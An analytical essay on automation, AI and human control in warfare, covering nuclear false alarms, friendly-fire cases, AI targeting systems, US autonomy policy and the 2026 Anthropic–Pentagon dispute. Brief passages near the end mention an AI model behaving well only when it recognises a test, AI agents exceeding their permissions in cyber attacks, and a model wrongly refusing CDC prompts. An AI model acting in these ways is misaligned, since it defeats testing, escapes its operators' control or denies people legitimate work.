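bad decisions = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that people accept

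If a system recommended 1,000 targets and 50 were wrong, reviewers who performed like the cadets would approve about 4 of the 50, and reviewers who performed like the comparable public would approve about 9. If reviewers approved wrong recommendations as readily as Claude Code users approve permission prompts, they would approve almost all 50. The system would then be making nearly all the decisions, even though a person had approved each one.

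The aircraft experiments do not support that last, extreme case. Most participants resisted most of the wrong advice, so human review can prevent many errors. However, resisting may be harder in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer who receives a list of proposed targets may never form an independent view. Participants could also check the easier answers against a picture in a few seconds, but a minister has no comparable way to check a claim that the enemy will back down if threatened. In the full survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice when the task was harder.

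The aircraft experiments also took only about ten minutes, so they could not test how participants would behave once they had time to become complacent. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check a system less carefully on the day it is wrong if it has been right for months. More capable systems will often be right more of the time, so they could gain influence without anyone deciding to give them more authority.

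There is good evidence that a machine's wrong advice sometimes changes a person's decision, but much weaker evidence that it would usually determine decisions about war. None of these studies gave commanders a language model's advice during a simulated crisis and measured how it changed their choices. The war games tested models without human decision-makers, and the aircraft experiments tested people with a yes-or-no recommendation, so it would be meaningless to multiply the rate of nuclear use in the war games by the rate at which people accepted advice in the aircraft experiments.

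Operators can also follow a machine without being biased themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training operators to be sceptical would do little to prevent this, because the senior officers who wrote the procedures would already have decided how much authority to give the machine.

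## The record of automation in weapons, targeting and nuclear warning

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. The count soon jumped to 200. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that produced the warnings, said they had no sign of any missiles. But the duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, and sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The computer had no authority to order an alert, but under those instructions its display was enough to trigger one.

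### American false alarms

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the incident and described the warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars then tracked the missiles, so a real attack should have shown up on both. If something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. A second type of call brought in senior commanders, and a third brought in the president.

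Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 calls of the first type about possible threats to North America, or roughly two a week. Four incidents led to a call of the second type, and none led to a call of the third.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | A radar picked up a falling rocket body | Telephoned the White House staff |
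| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Test software fed a simulated attack into the live system | Launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president |
| 15 March 1980 | A possible threat from one of four missiles | The missiles were real, but part of Soviet training | Assessed the threat |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A computer chip failed | Started bomber engines and launched an airborne command post in the Pacific |

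The October call woke Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In a more famous story about November, the adviser himself was a minute away from telling President Carter about 2,200 missiles, but that story comes from a second-hand account in a memoir published in 1996.

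NORAD constantly checked its telephone lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The June alarm began when the faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD could not see what it was sending. Officers elsewhere soon realised that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers.

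The November alarm was more convincing because the software simulated a recognisable attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), also from the National Security Archive, reports that NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. Again, the satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers called off the alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because only people could act on the warnings and they had judged them correctly. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, also trusted the human safeguards, although he told Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious". The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argues that the same errors might have ended worse during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The table supports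 his argument, since it shows that the Soviet Union launched four missiles less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles.

NORAD told the senators that equipment faults produced a false warning perhaps two or three times a year. At 2.5 a year, there would be 100 in 40 years. A machine with authority to launch would need only one of them. If people instead judged each warning, and mistook one in 1,000 for a real attack (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such mistake would be:

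1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

Human judgment makes an enormous difference here, but even a very low error rate adds up over decades. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, but Sagan argues that people would be more likely to believe a false warning in a crisis.

### Petrov and the Soviet procedure

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer signalled that satellites had detected several American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later recalled that he "just sat there for a few seconds" looking at the word "launch" on a red screen, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). His crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite images showed no missiles. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators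 reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov's judgment was right, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where three higher centres would have assessed it. The leadership would then have issued at most a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

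Few documents about Soviet incidents are available, so Podvig relies heavily on memoirs and interviews. His conclusion is still persuasive because the Soviet Union had a practical reason to wait. Its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for its leaders to make a considered decision before the first explosions. The United States had more warning time and adopted an option to launch while under attack, which the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair believed had weakened American safeguards. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, though Podvig doubts that this has changed the basic procedure.

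The poor reliability of Soviet equipment may have made mistaken orders less dangerous, because officers would probably have been readier to obey a more reliable system. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, in case an attack killed its leaders. Often called the Dead Hand, it used rockets to transmit launch orders directly to missiles in their silos. A reserve command post could start this process only if the leadership had already issued the preliminary command, nuclear weapons had exploded, and the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

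Soviet planners discussed a mode that would issue the launch order automatically once these conditions were met. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, though outsiders do not know how much discretion the officers at the reserve post had.

One argument in Perimeter's favour is that leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But its automatic mode would have launched missiles without a human decision, removing the last chance to notice that the conditions for launching were wrong. The danger would come entirely from the system's authority to start a nuclear war and the weapons connected to it, so making the software less intelligent would not make the system safer.

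### Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Other modellers expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Even if five billion people died, many others would survive, some in countries far from the fighting, and they might be able to rebuild.

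In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.074% that they would cause extinction. Nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%. Dividing each group's second figure by its first gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 1 in 50 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the experts. These ratios leave out permanent collapse without extinction, and nobody has seen a civilisation try to recover from a nuclear war. But they suggest that a simple machine with authority over nuclear weapons could far more easily cause an unprecedented disaster than a permanent one.

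### Two air-defence systems

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed the results, but the captain decided whether to fire. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told him it was descending towards the ship, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

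The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the officer advising the captain on air threats did not check the display in front of him before passing on reports that the airliner was descending. Medical experts on the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who already expect an attack reject information that does not fit. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. About seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than a minute to decide.

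The equipment made the mistake easier to make. An operator who asked the aircraft to identify itself had to move the search area by hand to follow it. He left the search area over the airport, so he probably received the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The captain's large screens could not show altitude. A sailor also checked the published flight schedule but missed the airliner. The U.S. Navy's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room and a time-zone difference. The US military's own inquiry recommended better displays but judged that the captain had acted reasonably, and the head of the US armed forces placed most of the blame on Iran.

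Patriot, which the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft, had more authority. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, because the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification.

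On 2 April, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, explains that the operators saw what looked like an incoming missile and readied their launchers. The system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited defense against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft in the air. The board called for more human control.

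More human control would have helped little on the Vincennes, where the machine had the correct altitude and the crew did not use it. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted a system that was wrong. In both cases a person had about a minute to find the error, which makes formal approval a weak safeguard whether the mistake is the crew's or the machine's.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

Machines can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. According to the joint report by the US market regulators, an investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

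Other firms' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, for example, its sales would rise from 900 to 2,700. Prices could collapse without any program malfunctioning. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

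Scharre extends this to a "flash war". If rival armed forces allow machines to return fire, one unexpected move could set off a series of attacks before any commander understands what is happening. War would be more dangerous than a market because enemies have no shared authority that can halt both sides at once, as an exchange can halt trading. Deaths also cannot be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash.

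But the trading programs already had permission to trade on their own. A flash war would require at least two governments to give their weapons comparable freedom and leave it in place during a tense encounter. Ships and aircraft also take time to move and run out of ammunition, so machines could destroy a patrol in seconds but could hardly fight a whole war that fast. Leaders would still decide how to respond, though perhaps with people already dead and little idea of who started the fighting. Attacks on computer networks fit the analogy better because they have fewer physical limits. No flash war has happened, so the idea remains a warning about how weapons given this authority by opposing sides can interact.

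### AI and the choice of targets

Recent military AI mostly recommends targets. Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, their former chief of staff, said that a machine had generated 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year in the past.

Much less is certain about Lavender. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target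 independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Lavender would have greatly influenced who died, even though its formal role was advisory. But the figures come from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't compare the system's recommendations with the strikes that followed.

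The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The system now combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose and assign targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army unit using it could match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting operation with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. This gain in efficiency does not show that the targets were better chosen.

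According to press reports, American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Public information does not show how far any particular strike depended on it. No one has disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, so that strike cannot be used as evidence for or against AI targeting.

In Ukraine, software steers some drones over the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has chosen through the drone's camera, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this can raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. These drones have some autonomy, because nobody can correct them at the end of the flight. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to hand control to the software earlier, and eventually to let the drone search for targets itself.

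### The case for more automation

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot need not fear for its life, so it can wait longer before firing. He also cites the Vincennes as a case where people saw what they expected. A program that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude might well have saved the airliner. In Ukraine, a drone that hits the chosen vehicle is also less likely to hit someone else.

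The strength of this argument depends on the task. A machine can measure altitude better than a frightened crew can. But there may be no reliable data to train or test a system that judges whether a man is a militant or whether a government intends to attack. More accurate weapons also may not reduce civilian deaths if armed forces use them to attack many more targets.

Armed forces rarely publish the figures needed to settle the matter. Nobody opens an inquiry when Aegis correctly identifies an airliner and the crew leaves it alone. Early-warning systems may have prevented wars by showing nervous leaders that no missiles were coming, but such successes leave few records. Near misses are also poorly recorded. Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had kept no records of false warnings caused by equipment before June 1980, and the false alarm of 28 May 1980 was not publicly known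 until 2012.

Patriot is one of the few systems with figures for both success and failure. The Defense Science Board judged all nine of its engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that with so many encounters, even a very low failure rate could be expected to result in a death.

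## United States policy on autonomy and AI in the military

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires without anyone approving the shot, and United States policy permits this. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. (The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War.)

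### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can watch and override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

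An operator can also select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a group, so a drone that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous. These examples show how the definitions work:

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that homes in on the vehicle its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, defensive | No |
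| A drone that searches an area for tanks of one model and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes |
| A program that attacks computer networks by itself | Outside the directive | No |

The central rule of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that weapon designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a drone and what it may attack, then leave each shot to the software.

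The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the 2012 wording, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. Leaving the word undefined is practical because the time available for judgment ranges from seconds for a sailor facing a missile to possibly days for a planner choosing a building to bomb. But it also makes the rule hard to break, because the officials who approve a weapon decide what standard it has to meet.

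The revision changed little else of substance. The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version omits "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

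Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that operators can switch the weapon off and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or prompt the operator for instructions. A weapon needs a new review if a change in its algorithms or targets takes it well beyond what the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

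The exemption for defensive weapons appears to cover the kind of system that killed three allied airmen in 2003. A Patriot unit that protects a base from missiles under an operator's supervision would still need testing but not senior review. The exemption applies whether the unit faces a heavy missile attack or is operating among many friendly aircraft, as it was when the airmen died.

The directive also covers only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

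Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

### New doctrine, a new memorandum and a new command

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates each action (a human "in the loop"), with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human "on the loop"). The chapter adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require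 "completely autonomous systems".

These passages describe a possible future and do not authorise any weapon. In the same document, the Pentagon cautions officers against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also accepts that reliance on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

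On 5 June, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It directs them to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. Eight AI companies had already agreed in May to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

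The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop can meet this requirement, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve attacks. It also gave Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews of it.

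That deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the Pentagon may have either missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, manual control as a fail-safe and records of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would help fill the gaps Hart and Goldwater found in the record of false missile warnings.

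The bill would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It does not try to stop autonomous weapons, since the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass Congress. The Senate's safeguards would also depend heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds.

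On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

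A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not address how independently those systems will choose their targets. A large fleet of remotely piloted drones would be compatible with it, although jamming would give the command a reason to want more autonomy, as it has in Ukraine.

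### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While officials were rewriting these policies, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, about who may limit what military AI does. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

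In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake might be. Anthropic also believed that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said that dropping its limits on these uses would contradict its founding purpose, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

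Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over the military. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

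Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March, the Pentagon made the designation formal. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
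|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, designation stayed in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Later position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

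The judges in the first rulings disagreed about what was at stake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges in Washington weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They left the designation in place but agreed to decide the case quickly.

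In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the government had violated the company's free-speech rights, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, but backed away from this claim once it was clear that the company had no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that officials did not trust Anthropic.

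Lin did not think the Pentagon really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security just days before he called Anthropic a security threat. Officials kept negotiating a contract after the designation and were still discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but ruled that it could not also impose these penalties.

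The appeals court read the other statute more broadly. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

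Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She did not think the Act covered a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning depends on the difference between contractual limits on Claude's use and training that makes it refuse requests. The two limits in Anthropic's contract did not change the software, and Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. But Anthropic does train its models to decline some requests. The Pentagon feared that it might train a later version to refuse a task the contract allowed, and a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Something similar had happened by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts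 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

The risk that a model may refuse orders is a good reason for an army not to depend on its supplier. It is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because the company had said openly what it would not allow and had offered to leave. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company that controls lawful military uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for commanders. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials argued in an October brief that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to their being designated a security risk.

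Both sides also argued from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a language model will do. Anthropic concluded that Claude should not have authority to kill. During oral argument in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the same unpredictability could justify the Pentagon's treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That argument would apply equally to models from Anthropic's competitors, which have signed contracts with the Pentagon.

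On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

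Anthropic's reasons for refusal, as Lin recounts them, do not include existential risk. Its objection to autonomous weapons is close to Dennett's worry about machines with more authority than competence, and could stop applying once a model became reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance would still apply, because a more capable model would be better at watching people.

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a brief supporting the Pentagon cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that advanced models pose to the world. If those statements are true, they are a reason for caution about every developer's models, including those the Pentagon has chosen instead of Anthropic's.

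### Speed as a reason to delegate

The doctrine's main argument for greater autonomy is that people may be too slow. In an invented example, 40 drones attack a base within one minute and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 12 shots in that time, so the other 28 drones get through. A machine could save many lives even if it made more mistakes per shot than the officer. A military that refuses to automate its defences may lose to an enemy that automates its attacks.

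The argument that humans react too slowly is persuasive for defence against missiles and drones, but Directive 3000.09 already permits these defences and exempts them from senior review. The argument is much weaker for attacks on buildings and people, where no incoming weapon limits the time to decide. The Pentagon expects AI to shorten the interval between finding a target and firing at it and to "increase the tempo of operations". That may bring a military advantage, but it leaves less time to notice a mistaken target, and the enemy has the same reason to speed up.

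AI can improve targeting without having any authority to attack. Some experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. A false alarm would delay a strike, which may be harmful, but staff could still correct that error, unlike a mistaken strike.

The case for restraint rests partly on military interests. On 12 June, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update to Directive 3000.09, especially one that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. According to his office, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether rivals might provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace.

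Ordinary testing could miss this second danger, because the enemy would be looking for situations in which the weapon fails. A weapon that made one mistake in 10,000 test encounters could make many more against an opponent who had learned how to trigger them. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", which is a strong argument for keeping the tests thorough even when commanders want the weapon quickly.

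Neither side has published the evidence that would settle how much to delegate to machines. Such evidence would need to compare people and machines on the same task, at the speed of a real attack and against an enemy trying to fool both. The answer would probably differ by task, so one rule for "AI in the military" is unlikely to be enough.

### Which limits the documents set

| Document | What it limits | How it treats loss of control |
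|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy, through bounds on time and area; authority, through senior review | As malfunction, which operators end by switching the weapon off |
| Hegseth's order on lawful use, January | Suppliers' power to restrict authority | Does not appear to address it |
| Targeting doctrine, April | Nothing firmly; it foresees more autonomy | As over-reliance on AI output |
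| Presidential memorandum, June | Companies' access to systems the military uses | As a need to monitor and correct |
| Senate bill, June | Autonomy, through supervision and manual control; authority over nuclear launch | As failure, with a record of incidents |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Authority | Not among its stated reasons |
| Memo on the new command, November | Nothing reported | Not reported |

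None of these documents limits the capability of AI systems, and the June memorandum is meant to increase it. In contrast, most signatories of the open letters that warn of extinction want to slow the development of stronger models. A weapons policy could reasonably leave such limits to other laws. But rules about the authority that officers may grant would offer little reassurance to anyone who believes that a capable enough system will take authority for itself.

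The directive's safeguards assume that a system will not work against its operators. The directive lists human error, software faults, jamming and enemy hacking among possible failures, and it requires developers to test for unanticipated behaviour. These tests are useful against ordinary defects but would be less useful against a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test. Operators with an off-switch would still face Wiener's problem of knowing in time when to use it.

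The June memorandum may also weaken developers' ability to restrict their own models as a safeguard. After the incidents in 2026, OpenAI could stop its most capable models from using tools because it controlled the computers they ran on. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable a model that the military depends on, or change it without the government's approval. There is a good reason for this, since a company could otherwise shut down a system during a war. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model would have to persuade officials to act, and those officials would need the staff and technical knowledge to do so quickly.

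The widest gap in US policy is in cyberspace, where AI agents have most clearly exceeded their permissions so far. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. If the Pentagon deployed agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, the directive would not require a senior review or a way to switch them off, though other military rules might restrain them.

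## International rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, so an American commander who follows it may face an enemy whose weapons have no such limits. A treaty could bind both sides. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years.

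### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as the Turkish news site Anews explains. A protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons.

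The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single one objects. By early September, 70 parties (55%) supported negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). One government can stop the others from using this forum to write a treaty, even though it could decline to join. It may want to block a treaty because the treaty would also put pressure on countries that don't join, for instance by making their weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

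An advantage of the consensus rule is that the major military powers at least tolerate anything the parties adopt. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban.

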